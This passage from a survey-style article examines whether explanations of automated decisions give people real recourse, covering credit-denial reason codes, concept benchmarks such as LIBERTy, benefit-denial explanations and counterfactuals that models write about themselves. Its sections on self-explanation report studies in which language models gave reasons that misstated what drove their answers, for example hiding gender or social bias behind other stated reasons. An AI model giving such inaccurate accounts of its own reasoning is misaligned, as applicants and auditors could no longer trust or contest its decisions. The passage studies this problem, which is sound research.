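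Removing immutable features from the list, the obvious remedy, reduced the share of explanations without a responsive feature only from 77.3% to 70.3% for SHAP, and from 92.7% to 76.8% for LIME. It helped more on the German data, where only 9 of the 36 features can change and SHAP's share fell from 100% to 65.1%. The filter removes features that nobody can change, but it keeps those that a particular person can change to no effect. For example, SHAP listed two changeable features, the average age of accounts and the share of revolving credit in use, for someone whose refusal could not be reversed by any change to their features.

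These results are calculated from models that researchers trained on public data, and none of them was a language model. No applicant received any of the notices, so the study can't show how people would interpret the reasons, which ones they would act on or how many would succeed. Some of the actions counted as feasible would be too expensive or slow for a real applicant, so recourse could be rarer in practice.

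Cheon and colleagues recommend listing only responsive features. On the FICO data with logistic regression, this would mean an average of 2.3 reasons for the 41.0% of denied applicants who could get approved by changing one feature. Under their proposal, lenders could withhold explanations from applicants who can't reverse their refusal, and alert developers or regulators. Cheon and colleagues present the method as a ready replacement for SHAP and LIME in complying with the rules, but this seems doubtful for notices under Regulation B. A lender owes reasons to everyone it refuses, and it may not leave out a principal reason just because the applicant can't change it.

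Leaving out such reasons would also make decisions harder to contest. Cheon and colleagues give a small example in which the most accurate model denies credit to everyone aged 60 or over, whatever their savings. Advice to save more wouldn't help these applicants, but knowing they were denied because of their age would at least let them ask whether the lender was allowed to use it. ECOA permits the use of age in certain credit scoring systems. A list of responsive features would therefore work better as an addition to the principal reasons, under a separate heading.

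### Direction and amount

Even a responsive feature can mislead an applicant who doesn't know how far to change it. Cheon and colleagues trained another XGBoost model on Give Me Some Credit, this time without converting the numbers into categories. For each of the 23,459 people refused credit, they sampled 500 possible changes to each changeable feature.

One applicant was using 99% of their available credit (their credit utilisation). Lowering this to 66% would have led to approval, but lowering it further to 55% would not. The model approved this person below 50.4% and between 65.1% and 67.7%, but refused them between those two ranges. Another applicant earned $4,100 a month, and a change in income alone would have led to approval only if income fell by at least $581. Regulation B doesn't require lenders to state a direction or an amount, so a lender could give just "credit utilisation"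 or "income" as the reason in these cases.

SHAP listed income in 48.1% of its explanations, and changing income alone could have led to approval in about a fifth of those. Cheon and colleagues then looked for features that met three conditions: changing the feature alone would lead to approval, any change beyond some threshold would still do so, and the change was in the direction most people would expect. Fewer than 7% of the explanations from SHAP or LIME contained any such feature.

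The responsiveness score has the same gap. If the applicant with a utilisation of 0.99 could reach any lower value, and all values counted equally, the score would be about 0.54, but it wouldn't show that a utilisation of 0.55 is a bad target. Cheon and colleagues suggest adding thresholds to the notice or using a linear model, for which moving further in the right direction never hurts. A linear model would rule out the gap in the utilisation case but not necessarily in the income case, because it could still give income a negative weight. The experiment used one XGBoost model on one dataset, so it doesn't show how common either case is in practice.

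### What a label like "credit history" would change

Suppose a lender has a language model read the whole application, including the credit report and a letter from the applicant, and the explanation for a refusal is "credit history". This concept-level explanation is broader than most reason codes and would probably not satisfy Regulation B. According to its commentary, a lender that refuses someone because their credit history reveals delinquent debts has to disclose the delinquent debts. One of the sample forms uses "Your Credit History" only as a heading for more specific reasons.

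A broad concept could help people who need to change several related features. Suppose an applicant will be approved only after reducing both the share of credit in use and the number of cards with a balance. Each feature has a responsiveness score of 0 because changing it alone doesn't work. A score for the whole concept of credit history would cover three possible actions (changing one feature, the other, or both). One of the three works, so the concept would score 1/3. Advice to work on credit history would then be more useful than a list that treats each feature as a separate remedy. Nobody has calculated how many of the 36.8% who needed joint changes would benefit. Someone who also has to earn more would need a second concept.

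The label would also cover some useful features that SHAP and LIME leave out, but mainly because it is so broad. In the FICO data, "credit history" could include a payment that was once 90 days late, the time since the last late payment, and the share of revolving credit in use. The applicant can't change the first, can only wait for the second, and can reduce the third by paying off debt. Filtering out immutable features would no longer help, because the filter would have to keep the whole concept if any part of it could change. The missing information about direction and amount would also be a bigger problem. An applicant can at least guess that a lender prefers a higher income, but "more credit history" isn't a clear goal. For people with fixed refusals, the label would still suggest that something could be done.

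A broad label would be worse for contesting a decision. An applicant who reads "collection action or judgment" knows which entry to check, but one who reads "credit history" has to check the entire report and may not recognise which entry mattered. A factor that stands in for a protected characteristic would also be harder to notice under a broad label. Barocas and colleagues were concerned that explanations selected for recourse could conceal such factors, and a vague label could do so even if it was not selected for recourse.

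When a language model assesses the application, the applicant can also change the wording of their letter. If the letter explains that a hospital stay caused a missed payment, clearer wording might improve the model's assessment of the applicant's credit history even though the record stays the same. A responsiveness score would then require a list of feasible rewordings, and the score would depend on which ones were included. The lender could still test a few specific changes, such as a lower card balance or a document confirming the hospital stay. It could report the results under "credit history" along with the entry that led to the refusal, so that the applicant could check the entry and try one of the changes.

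## Whether concept explanations name what moves the output

Researchers can check a reason given for a credit denial by changing a number and rerunning the model. A CV has no number for leadership, so they have to compare the model's outputs for two versions of the text that differ in how much leadership they show. Benchmarks for concept-level explanations contain many such pairs, and researchers use them to compare the actual change in output with the change an explanation method predicts.

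### The effect of a concept

The change in output is called the individual causal concept effect (ICaCE):

ICaCE(x, c → c′) = E[ f(X) | do(C = c′), ε ] − f(x)

The original text is x, the concept is C, and its old and new values are c and c′. The term do(C = c′) means setting the concept to its new value instead of searching for texts that already have it. Comparing existing CVs would mix the effects of leadership experience and age, because applicants with more leadership experience also tend to be older. The term ε stands for everything else that shaped the text, such as the writer's style and circumstances, and stays the same. E averages over any remaining randomness. The output f is a list of probabilities, one for each possible answer, so the effect is also a list.

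Many explanation methods give importance scores on a scale of their own, which researchers can't compare directly with a change in probability. They can still check the order. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, require an explanation to rank one concept above another exactly when the first has the larger effect. They call this order-faithfulness, and give the example of a hiring model where someone needs to know whether gender counts for more than experience. Toker and colleagues turned the requirement into a score for their LIBERTy benchmark. For two concept changes to the same text, it is

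OF = share of possible answers for which sign(ICaCE₁ − ICaCE₂) = sign(M₁ − M₂)

where M₁ and M₂ are the effects according to the explanation. Suppose a model sorts CVs into three groups:

| | Not recommended | Potential hire | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real effect of more experience | −0.30 | +0.10 | +0.20 |
| Real effect of a certificate | −0.10 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Experience, according to the explanation | −0.20 | 0 | +0.20 |
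| Certificate, according to the explanation | −0.05 | +0.05 | 0 |

Subtracting the certificate's effects from those of experience gives (−0.20, +0.05, +0.15) for the real effects and (−0.15, −0.05, +0.20) for the explanation. The signs agree for two of the three groups, so the score is 2/3. The benchmark averages this score over many texts and pairs of changes. Random guesses would score about 0.5 if no two effects were equal. A separate measure, the error distance, compares the sizes and directions of the effects, and a perfect explanation has a distance of 0.

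### From restaurant reviews to CVs

*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) is an early benchmark of this kind. Crowdworkers rewrote 2,299 restaurant reviews, changing one aspect of the meal each time (food, service, ambiance or noise), which produced a collection of 15,089 texts. In a simplified example, a review praises the lobster but complains of a rude waiter, and rewriting it to make the waiter friendly raises its rating from four stars to five. The benchmark tested how well six published explanation methods could estimate the effect of such changes on a model that predicts the rating. Most did no better than a simple baseline, which found another real review with the desired combination of aspects and compared the model's outputs for the two reviews.

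Gat and colleagues used language models to rewrite the reviews. Across five rating models, the average error was 0.28 to 0.32 with these generated counterfactuals and 0.52 with the best method for finding a similar review. They also proved that approximate counterfactuals always rank concepts correctly if they lead, on average, to the same output as the true counterfactuals, while a method that relies only on observed data can fail because of a hidden common cause. CEBaB can't be used to test this condition, because its human editors were also guessing how the review would have read with the concept changed.

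Toker and colleagues avoid the guesswork by writing the rules first. In their CV data, for example, work experience follows this equation, rounded and kept between 0 and 2:

work experience = 0.5 × age group + 0.3 × education + noise

One applicant is aged 33 to 44 (age group 1), left education after high school (0) and has a noise value of 0.2. The sum is 0.7, which rounds to 1 and stands for 6 to 10 years of experience. To find the effect of a doctorate (3), the procedure keeps the age group and noise value and recalculates. The sum becomes 1.6, which rounds to 2 and stands for 11 to 25 years. Other equations update volunteering, certificates and socioeconomic status. GPT-4o then writes a new CV from the new values, using the same narrative template and personal details. It chooses words without randomness, so any difference between the CVs comes from the changed values and the way GPT-4o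 expresses them.

One of the other two datasets contains posts by patients with migraine, sinusitis or influenza. The other contains interviews with nurses, from which a model predicts whether they have experienced workplace violence. The three datasets provide 3,247 pairs of texts, and the texts average more than 300 words. Human annotators found 94% of the intended concept values in a sample of the texts, but only 85% in the CVs.

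The pairs can differ in more than the intended concept. In one published example, only the applicant's socioeconomic status was meant to change, from low to medium, but the new CV also adds a mention of opportunities to lead teams. Toker and colleagues treat GPT-4o as part of the process that produces the texts, so under their definition any effect of this addition counts as an effect of socioeconomic status. Someone who wanted to know whether the screening model favours wealthier applicants could easily mistake its response to leadership experience for a preference for wealth.

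### How eight methods performed

Toker and colleagues tested eight methods on five models. They trained three of the models (DeBERTa-v3, T5 and Qwen-2.5) for the tasks and used Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o without further training. Five of the methods use matching, which means searching for existing texts that resemble the original but have the new concept value.

| Method | How it estimates an effect | Order-faithfulness | Error distance |
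|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned matching | Matches texts by similarity, according to a model trained for the same task | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Concept-vector matching | Matches texts with similar predictions for all concepts | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| Approximate matching | Matches texts whose other predicted concepts are the same, with at most one exception | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Sentence matching | Matches texts with similar general meaning | 0.65 | 0.49 |
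| Pretrained matching | Matches texts by similarity, according to a general language model | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Generated counterfactuals | Has Gemini 1.5 Pro edit the text | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Concept erasure | Removes the concept from the activations (disease data and three models only) | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| ConceptSHAP | Scores directions in the activations, for a whole dataset only | – | – |

The best average, 0.74, overstates how well fine-tuned matching explains language models. The method uses a DeBERTa model trained for the same task to judge similarity, and it scored 0.88 when the model to be explained was also a trained DeBERTa. It scored 0.70 for GPT-4o and, averaged over the three datasets, only 0.58 for Llama-3.1.

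Toker and colleagues also ranked the concepts by their average effect over a whole dataset. For GPT-4o on CVs, the three most influential were work experience, education and race. The top three from fine-tuned matching had age in place of race, and the top three from generated counterfactuals had socioeconomic status. Every method they compared missed a top-three concept in at least one published ranking, although fine-tuned matching found all three for a disease model. The errors in the CV rankings would matter little to an applicant looking for ways to improve, because both lists include experience and education, but they would mislead someone who suspected racial discrimination, because both leave out race.

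### Why generated counterfactuals fell behind

Generated counterfactuals were the best method on CEBaB but did about as well as guessing on LIBERTy. In CEBaB, people and language models both had to change the words about the service in a short review and leave the rest alone, so their texts were similar, as were the effects. In LIBERTy, a change in education can also add years of experience and a certificate. Gemini's prompt listed the concepts that might change as a result but didn't specify by how much.

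Nobody could have guessed some of these side effects. For example, the CV data code race as a number from 0 to 3, and the equation for education adds 0.4 times that number. Matching methods have an advantage here because they choose from texts that the same equations produced. The prompt also affected the scores. In a comparison on CVs with the three trained models, a prompt listing every concept scored 0.58, while the one Toker and colleagues chose for their main experiments scored 0.54.

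The right kind of counterfactual depends on what the person intends to do. LIBERTy's method, which follows the consequences of a change, suits someone who goes back to university, because she will change several things about herself. Someone who only rewrites a paragraph will change the text much as CEBaB's editors did, and the most direct test for her is to run the model on the exact CV she plans to send. The poor result on LIBERTy therefore doesn't show that generated edits are useless for advice about wording.

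### GPT-4o and demographic concepts

LIBERTy also measures how strongly each model responds to a concept. The score is the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities, and the equations give a reference value for the concept's effect on the applicant's actual quality label. The table gives the results for GPT-4o on CVs.

| Concept | Effect in the equations | Effect on GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Education | 1.36 | 0.68 |
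| Age | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| Work experience | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Race | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Certificates | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| Gender | 0.37 | 0.21 |

Toker and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o responds weakly to demographic concepts, probably because developers train models to be less biased. Its responses to race, age and gender are weak, but so is its response to certificates, and its response to education is only half the reference value. GPT-4o was never trained on these data, so there was no reason to expect it to reproduce their equations. The pattern also fails in the workplace violence data, where changing a nurse's race had an effect of 0.72 on GPT-4o, compared with 0.48 in the equations.

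These are total effects, which makes bias harder to investigate. In the CV equations, race and gender affect education, so changing either one may also change the education listed in the new CV. An effect of 0.42 could mean that GPT-4o responded to race, to the different degree, or to both. To separate the two, an auditor would have to change race while keeping education the same. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results provide little evidence about how current models treat demographic information.

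### Reasons that models give for themselves

The methods in LIBERTy estimate effects from outside the model's own account of itself. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, tested the reasons that models write alongside their answers. For each concept in a question they calculated two numbers:

- The causal effect measures how much the model's answers change when GPT-4o rewrites the question to alter or remove the concept. It is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if the answers keep the same probabilities and grows as they move apart.
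- The explanation-implied effect is the share of the model's explanations that present the concept as an influence.

Faithfulness is the correlation, across the concepts in a question, between the size of a concept's effect and how often the explanations cite it. It is high when the explanations often cite the concepts with large effects and seldom cite the others. Matton and colleagues change one concept and keep the rest fixed, so their measure is closer than LIBERTy's total effects to what a person needs when contesting the use of gender.

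In the paper's opening example, GPT-3.5's explanations don't match what moved its choices. Asked to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job, it chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it chose the older candidate, now a woman, in 70%. The explanations cited skills, character and age but never gender.

The main experiments used 30 questions designed to elicit social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams, with 50 responses to each version of a question. On the bias questions, faithfulness was 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. On the medical questions, it was 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34 respectively. Because the samples are small, the estimates are very uncertain (0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o on the bias questions), and the models' true ranking could differ.

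One medical question describes a young woman who collapses at cheerleading practice and refuses food. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answers (0.32), but none of its explanations mentioned it. They all mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07, so a doctor relying on the explanations would have checked her vital signs instead of her mental state.

A low score doesn't show what kind of problem an explanation hides. Another question asks which of two volunteers at a bake sale is incompetent, a rich man or a low-income man. GPT-4o nearly always answered that this was undetermined and gave the question's ambiguity as the reason. But when the researchers removed the information about wealth, it often chose the man who had asked for help. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training had made the model cautious about social groups. GPT-3.5 had the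 highest score on the bias questions, but its explanations concealed social bias more often than GPT-4o's did. Concealed bias is usually more serious than concealed caution for someone who wants to contest a decision.

### Removing the reasons from the text

A simpler test is to delete each concept that a model cites and ask again. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) did this with 150 medical exam questions and six models, including GPT-4o-mini, MedGemma and a version of DeepSeek-R1. The models cited five clinical concepts with each answer. The researchers removed the explicit mention of one concept at a time and counted that concept as causal if the answer changed. By this measure, 23.3% of the cited concepts were causal. The share was 21.2% for correct answers and 39.8% for incorrect ones. The researchers take this as a sign that models often reach the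 right answer by a shortcut and justify it afterwards.

The method can't support such a strong reading. A well-founded diagnosis often rests on several clues, and removing any one of them won't change it, even if the model used them all. Correct answers are especially likely to have several clues behind them, so a low score for them may reflect good evidence rather than a false explanation. Bolla and colleagues acknowledge that redundant clues can distort the score.

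Random variation could distort this measure in the other direction. The same study had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each question without changing its clinical content. Averaged over the six models, the answers changed for 22.5% of these paraphrases, about as often as when a cited concept was removed. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because a paraphrase changes more words than a deletion does, but the study doesn't subtract any background rate of changed answers. For DeepSeek-R1, deletions changed the answer far more often than paraphrases did (33% against 14%), which suggests that many of its cited concepts affected its answers. For MiniMax-M2.5, the rates were 13% and 14%. Unstable answers would also help explain why incorrect answers scored higher, since a model that is unsure may change its answer after almost any edit.

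The study's worked example adds to the doubt. In a case about a newborn with a cleft palate and a heart defect, GPT-4o-mini cites "DiGeorge syndrome" as one of its reasons. Bolla and colleagues count this concept as causal, but the case as printed never names the syndrome. The model inferred it, so it is unclear what text they could have deleted.

### Evidence from other recent work

Bolla and colleagues tested only the concepts that a model cited, so their method can't find influences that the model left out. An auditor may not know which other concepts to test. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes an automated search in which a language model proposes concepts that might matter, varies the inputs, and tests whether the decisions change. Across seven models and three decision tasks, the search found known effects of gender and race in hiring. It also found effects of Spanish fluency,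 English proficiency and formal writing that the models' reasoning did not mention. An applicant could easily change the formality of her CV if she knew that it affected the decision.

Knowing which features are active inside a model doesn't by itself show which ones affect its output. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) compares the sparse autoencoder features active when a model reasons in writing with those active when it answers directly. The two sets overlapped substantially in five models, but the overlap did not show whether the shared features caused the answer. Removing features was a better test, and some of the features that affected the answer had no counterpart in the written reasoning.

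*LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) used LIBERTy's disease data with newer models, including Qwen3-14B and gpt-oss-20b. The study had each model propose its own concepts, then mapped how these led to its predictions. No correct map exists to compare these maps with, so the study tested whether the concepts linked to a prediction predict it better than other sets of concepts do. This is weaker evidence than LIBERTy's paired texts provide.

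Other results are more favourable to models' own explanations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that these explanations help other models predict what the explained model will do in related cases, correcting about a third of the wrong predictions for the best models. An explanation can help with these predictions even if it leaves out a concept such as gender, as long as that concept seldom changes the answer in the cases tested.

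Training may also improve the match. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) rewards a model for mentioning an added piece of information if and only if it changes the decision. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that asking a model to explain itself may alter the decision, which is a problem for all tests of this type. An employer who normally runs a screening model without explanations would have to check that turning them on doesn't change its decisions.

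### A correct ranking and the person who reads it

A perfectly order-faithful explanation of GPT-4o's decisions on the LIBERTy CVs would rank work experience, education and race highest. An applicant would need years to change either of the first two and couldn't change the third. Even a correct ranking doesn't show whether acting on a stated reason would reverse the decision. But if the ranking is wrong, advice based on it can work only by luck. An applicant whose explanation ranked certificates above work experience might spend months on a course, although certificates had less than a third as much effect on GPT-4o's output.

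## Whether reasons written by language models lead to a different decision

Someone can act on a true reason and still get the same refusal. In a case from Arunkumar V's benchmark, a family applies for public housing in the United States. Its assets are above the $100,000 limit, and it owns a home that it could live in. Under the rules of the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), either fact bars admission. The language model Gemma-4-12B, which had both the rules and the application, gave the excess assets as the reason for the refusal. That reason is accurate and cites the right regulation. But if the family reapplies with assets under the limit, it will be refused again because it still owns the home.

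### Sufficient and contrastive reasons

Two definitions from formal logic show when this happens. A sufficient reason for a refusal is a set of facts that guarantees the refusal whatever the other facts are. A contrastive reason is a set of facts that could lead to approval if they changed. Neither set can include unnecessary facts. The family's refusal has two sufficient reasons, {assets} and {home}, because either fact alone guarantees it. It has only one contrastive reason, {assets, home}, because the family has to change both to be approved.

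Arunkumar V calls an explanation recourse-valid if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision, while the request stays the same. Let x be the facts of the case, D the decision rule and Δ the cited facts that the person may change. The explanation is recourse-valid if

D(y) = approval for some y that differs from x only in Δ

This is true exactly when Δ contains at least one fact from every sufficient reason. The argument has two halves:

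- Suppose the explanation misses one sufficient reason. Whatever the family does about the cited facts, the facts in the missed reason stay as they are, and they are enough for a refusal.
- Suppose instead that no change to the cited facts leads to approval. Then the facts that the explanation leaves out are enough for a refusal by themselves, so they contain a sufficient reason that the explanation missed.

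Gemma's explanation cites only the assets, so it misses {home}. Citing only the home would fail in the same way, but citing both would succeed.

An explanation doesn't have to state every reason in full. Under the rules for food assistance, one sufficient reason for refusing a student is that they study at least half-time and qualify for no exemption. Changing either fact removes this reason, so citing one of them is enough. If all the sufficient reasons share a fact, an explanation that cites only that fact gives recourse. The rule is an established result about formal explanations, and it lets anyone with the decision rules work out in advance when a single correct reason won't give recourse.

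The rule also matters to someone who contests a decision because a fact is wrong. If the housing authority has overstated the family's savings, correcting the figure won't get the family a home, because the other reason still applies. The family could start from one reason to object to the asset limit itself, but it would still need to deal with the second before it could move in.

*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) defines the same two kinds of reason for concepts inside image classifiers. A set of concepts is sufficient if the classifier gives the same answer after the researchers erase every other concept from its activations. A set is contrastive if erasing only that set changes the answer. For one picture of a ship, "harbour" alone was sufficient.

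The housing case has two sufficient reasons, but a single image can have hundreds. For photos of cars that one classifier recognised correctly, one of the search methods found an average of 548 sufficient and 1,602 contrastive reasons per image. With so many, someone who learns one sufficient reason still knows little about how to change the answer. A contrastive reason is more useful for that, but only to someone who can erase concepts from the activations.

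### Seven sets of rules and twenty models

Arunkumar V's benchmark has seven sets of rules. For each set, a program makes the decisions and a language model only explains them. Three sets cover eligibility for public benefits: HUD housing, food assistance (SNAP) and federal student aid. The other four control access to computer systems, such as who may edit a shared document. The study used 60 denials from each set, 30 with several sufficient reasons and 30 with only one, for a total of 420 cases.

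Twenty models, ranging from open models with 8 billion parameters to Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, explained these denials. The larger ones explained only the 210 cases with several reasons. Each model was given the request, the decision and usually the rules, and by default was told to write two to four sentences for an audit log. The study collected 141,750 explanations, using several versions of the prompt and taking five answers to each. Another language model listed the facts that each explanation cited, and a program calculated whether changing those facts could reverse the decision. On 200 explanations that a person also labelled, the person's labels and the model's led to the same verdict 95% of the time.

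In six of the seven sets of rules, at least 95% of the denials with several reasons had no single reason that gave recourse. The exception was a set of access rules based on GitHub, where the reasons share a fact about the user's role. In the food assistance rules, 2,176 of the 3,108 combinations of facts that lead to a denial have more than one reason. But real applicants are not spread evenly over these combinations, so the count doesn't measure how common the problem is in practice.

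### Correct reasons and useful reasons

Arunkumar V measured how well checking whether an explanation gives a correct reason separates explanations that give recourse from those that don't. The measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen explanation that gives recourse scores higher than a randomly chosen one that doesn't, with ties counted as half, so guessing scores 0.5. For the 11 smallest models, the check scored 0.93 on denials with one reason and 0.49 on denials with several. With all 20 models included, it also scored 0.49 on denials with several reasons. Among explanations that stated at least one sufficient reason in full, 37% gave no recourse.

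More capable models did much better. On denials with several reasons, the five frontier models gave recourse in 92% to 99% of cases, the open models with 27 to 32 billion parameters in 44% to 97%, and the 11 smaller open models in 23% to 70%. All 11 smaller models did worse than a random choice of the same number of relevant facts would have, probably because they used several facts to describe one reason in detail.

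Every group did worse as the number of reasons grew. The table gives the average share of explanations that were recourse-valid. The "reasoning" column covers four open models that wrote out their reasoning before answering.

| Sufficient reasons | Fewest facts to change, on average | Small open models | Small open models, asked for every rule | Open models with reasoning | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
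| 1 | 1.0 | 89% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 1.9 | 59% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| 3 | 2.9 | 33% | 71% | 92% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 4.5 | 12% | 43% | 76% | 84% |

The last row is based on only 34 denials. The frontier models ran at low reasoning effort or their default setting, and more effort helped some of them on these hard cases. Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 76% to 93% and GPT-6 Luna from 76% to 88%, but Claude Haiku 4.5 reached only 78%.

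In these 34 cases, reversing the decision required changing 4.5 facts on average. A notice that gave only four reasons, as is customary in US credit denials, could therefore leave some applicants with no way to succeed.

The percentages in the table also overstate what applicants could do, because they are calculated as if applicants could change everything except the request itself, including their citizenship. Under the three sets of benefit rules, 45% to 86% of the denials with several reasons left applicants no realistic recourse. Explaining such a denial honestly would mean telling the applicant that nothing they can change will help. The study did not measure whether the models did this.

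### Asking for every reason, or supplying them

The simplest remedy was to add a sentence to the prompt asking the model to name every rule or missing permission that caused the denial. This helped all 14 open models that had given recourse in less than 90% of cases. The frontier models had little room to improve and gained at most five percentage points. But small models then cited 4.6 facts on average instead of 3.3, and for ten of the 11, a larger share of those facts was irrelevant. An applicant might spend time on facts that played no part in the decision.

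Arunkumar V tried further remedies on three small models. The table shows the share of the models' explanations that were recourse-valid when a denial had several reasons.

| Prompt | Qwen3-14B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the denial (default) | 40% | 23% | 31% |
| Tell the person exactly what to change | 34% | 25% | 29% |
| Name every rule that caused the denial | 79% | 84% | 55% |
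| Default, with the smallest sufficient change supplied | 90% | 79% | 58% |
| Explain every reason, with all reasons supplied | 98% | 99.7% | 87% |

Asking what the person should change made almost no difference, although an applicant would naturally ask this. The last two prompts contain information that a program calculated from the rules. A benefits agency could supply this information because it has the rules in a form that a program can check. The language model would then only have to put the answer into readable sentences.

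When four open models wrote out their reasoning first, their share of recourse-valid explanations also rose, from between 40% and 77% to between 89% and 99%. The two that were also tested with both reasoning and the request for every rule reached 97% to 98%, but they gave recourse in only 84% to 90% of the cases with four or more reasons.

An agency that can't calculate the reasons might ask a second language model to check each explanation, but the results depend heavily on how the question is worded. When Arunkumar V asked three models whether the stated reasons were true, they gave high ratings to 84% to 89% of the explanations, and the ratings did little to separate the useful explanations from the rest (AUROC 0.56 to 0.62). Arunkumar V also asked whether the request would succeed if the person changed only the facts named. On this question, the AUROC was 0.97 for GPT-6 Luna and 0.92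 for Gemma-4-31B, but only 0.67 for Qwen3.8-27B. An agency would still need some cases with known answers to find out whether its chosen model was reliable.

### Following the advice as written

Recourse validity requires only that some change to the cited facts would change the decision. The explanation might not recommend that change. For example, it could cite both the family's assets and its home but advise the family only to reduce its assets.

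Arunkumar V tested the advice itself with the same three small models and the prompt that asks exactly what the person should change. Between 81% and 86% of the explanations proposed a specific change. The study applied each proposal as written and reran the decision program, which approved the request for only 17% to 21% of the explanations. By comparison, 25% to 34% of the same explanations were recourse-valid. Even among those, the advice worked 59% to 64% of the time.

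Supplying the smallest sufficient change raised the success rate to between 30% and 69%. In a separate test, 13 models, including two frontier models, explained the denial to the person who made the request. The advice worked as written in 8% to 56% of these explanations. A language model identified the proposed changes in all these tests, and nobody checked its work by hand. The exact rates are therefore less certain than the gap between advice that could work and advice that did.

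In all these results, the models explain decisions made by a separate program. The program applies written rules exactly, and the default prompt includes those rules. Removing them from the prompt lowered Gemma-4-31B's share of recourse-valid explanations from 97% to 58%, and from 100% to 15% in the housing cases. A language model that rejects a CV may have no such rules to read, because the decision comes from its own computation. The figures for frontier models therefore don't show how well those models would explain their own decisions.

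### The factors a model cites for its own decisions

Researchers can still test a model's reasons for its own decision by changing the input. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, asked eight versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini models to match clients with financial advisers and to rate the risk of prompts. Each model named the three factors that had influenced its decision most, in order. The researchers then gave every factor two scores:

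- Necessity is how often the decision changes when only this factor changes.
- Sufficiency is how often the decision stays the same when this factor remains and the researchers hide or remove the other changeable information.

In the adviser task, each of 100 invented clients had 18 characteristics, such as age and financial goals. The models' rankings agreed only weakly with the measured scores, with an average correlation of about 0.35 for both necessity and sufficiency. In 58% of responses, a factor the model did not name scored higher than the lowest-scoring factor it did name. The models did better on prompt risk, where each prompt had only three or four risky elements. There, an unnamed factor scored higher than the lowest-scoring named one in 26% of responses on necessity and 9% on sufficiency.

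Necessity is closer to what an applicant needs because it shows what happens if one factor changes. In a comparison that used Claude Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, giving the first-named factor a contrasting value changed the decision about 62% of the time, compared with 32% for the third-named factor. But the comparison counted any different decision as a change, even if it wasn't the one an applicant would want.

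As with the medical answers that rested on several clues, a low necessity score doesn't prove that a factor was irrelevant. In the housing case, the assets and the home would each have a necessity of zero.

### Counterfactuals that models write for themselves

A more direct approach is to ask the model how the input would have to differ for its answer to change. Researchers call the reply a self-generated counterfactual. They then submit the changed input in a new conversation, and the counterfactual is valid if the model gives the other answer.

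Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested whether such changes worked and whether they were larger than necessary. Seven models predicted whether a person earned over $50,000, whether a house cost over $1.5 million and whether a patient had heart disease. Each case had only two to four features, so the researchers could run a model on every combination and see exactly where its answer changed.

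When the prompt only asked for a counterfactual, nearly all the answers were valid, but many changed the input much more than necessary. The counterfactuals from OpenAI's o3 always changed the answer, but on the heart disease task they exceeded the smallest sufficient change by half the possible range on average. When asked how a cheaper house could count as expensive, o3 chose the largest house available (10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors) in 46% of cases.

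When the prompt asked for the smallest change that would work, the models usually changed too little. Average validity on the income task fell from 97% to 36%. Across all three tasks, the models found the exact smallest change in 15% of cases, compared with 3% under the first prompt.

Both errors matter to someone seeking recourse. Advice that overshoots will still work, but following it could take years of unnecessary effort. If the advice falls short, all the effort is wasted, because the person makes the change and gets the same answer.

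To find out why the counterfactuals failed, Mayne and colleagues reworded the income task's question to Llama 3.3 70B in 50 ways. Of its failed counterfactuals, 91% failed under every wording, so random variation in the answers was not the main cause. Poor arithmetic could not explain all the failures either, since the models trained to reason could compare distances almost perfectly. But in 30 reasoning texts, a version of DeepSeek-R1 never explicitly tried to predict its own answer, and it often wrote as if another model would make the decision. Telling it to predict its own answers raised validity only from 21% to 23%.

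Reasoning may have helped with the benefit rules but not here because a model can work through written rules one by one, while no text in the prompt describes where its own answer will change.

In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) tested seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and found that the share of valid counterfactuals varied widely between tasks. On hypothetical decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan, between 33% and 90% were valid, depending on the model. When the models predicted income from census descriptions, the range was 0% to 100%, although the model at 0% had almost never produced a usable counterfactual. On school mathematics problems, the range was 0% to 13%. That task is harder because the revised problem has to lead to one particular number. In one example, Llama-3.1-70B had to revise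 a problem so that the answer became 25. The correct answer to the revised problem was 22, and the model itself answered 26.

The results also depended on whether the model could still see the earlier conversation. When the original answer and the request for a counterfactual were visible, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model's validity rose from 13% to 61% on the mathematics problems but fell from 90% to 77% on the decisions about people. A screening model would normally receive a revised CV without that conversation, so advice that appears to work in the original chat may fail when the applicant applies again.

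### Whether larger models do better

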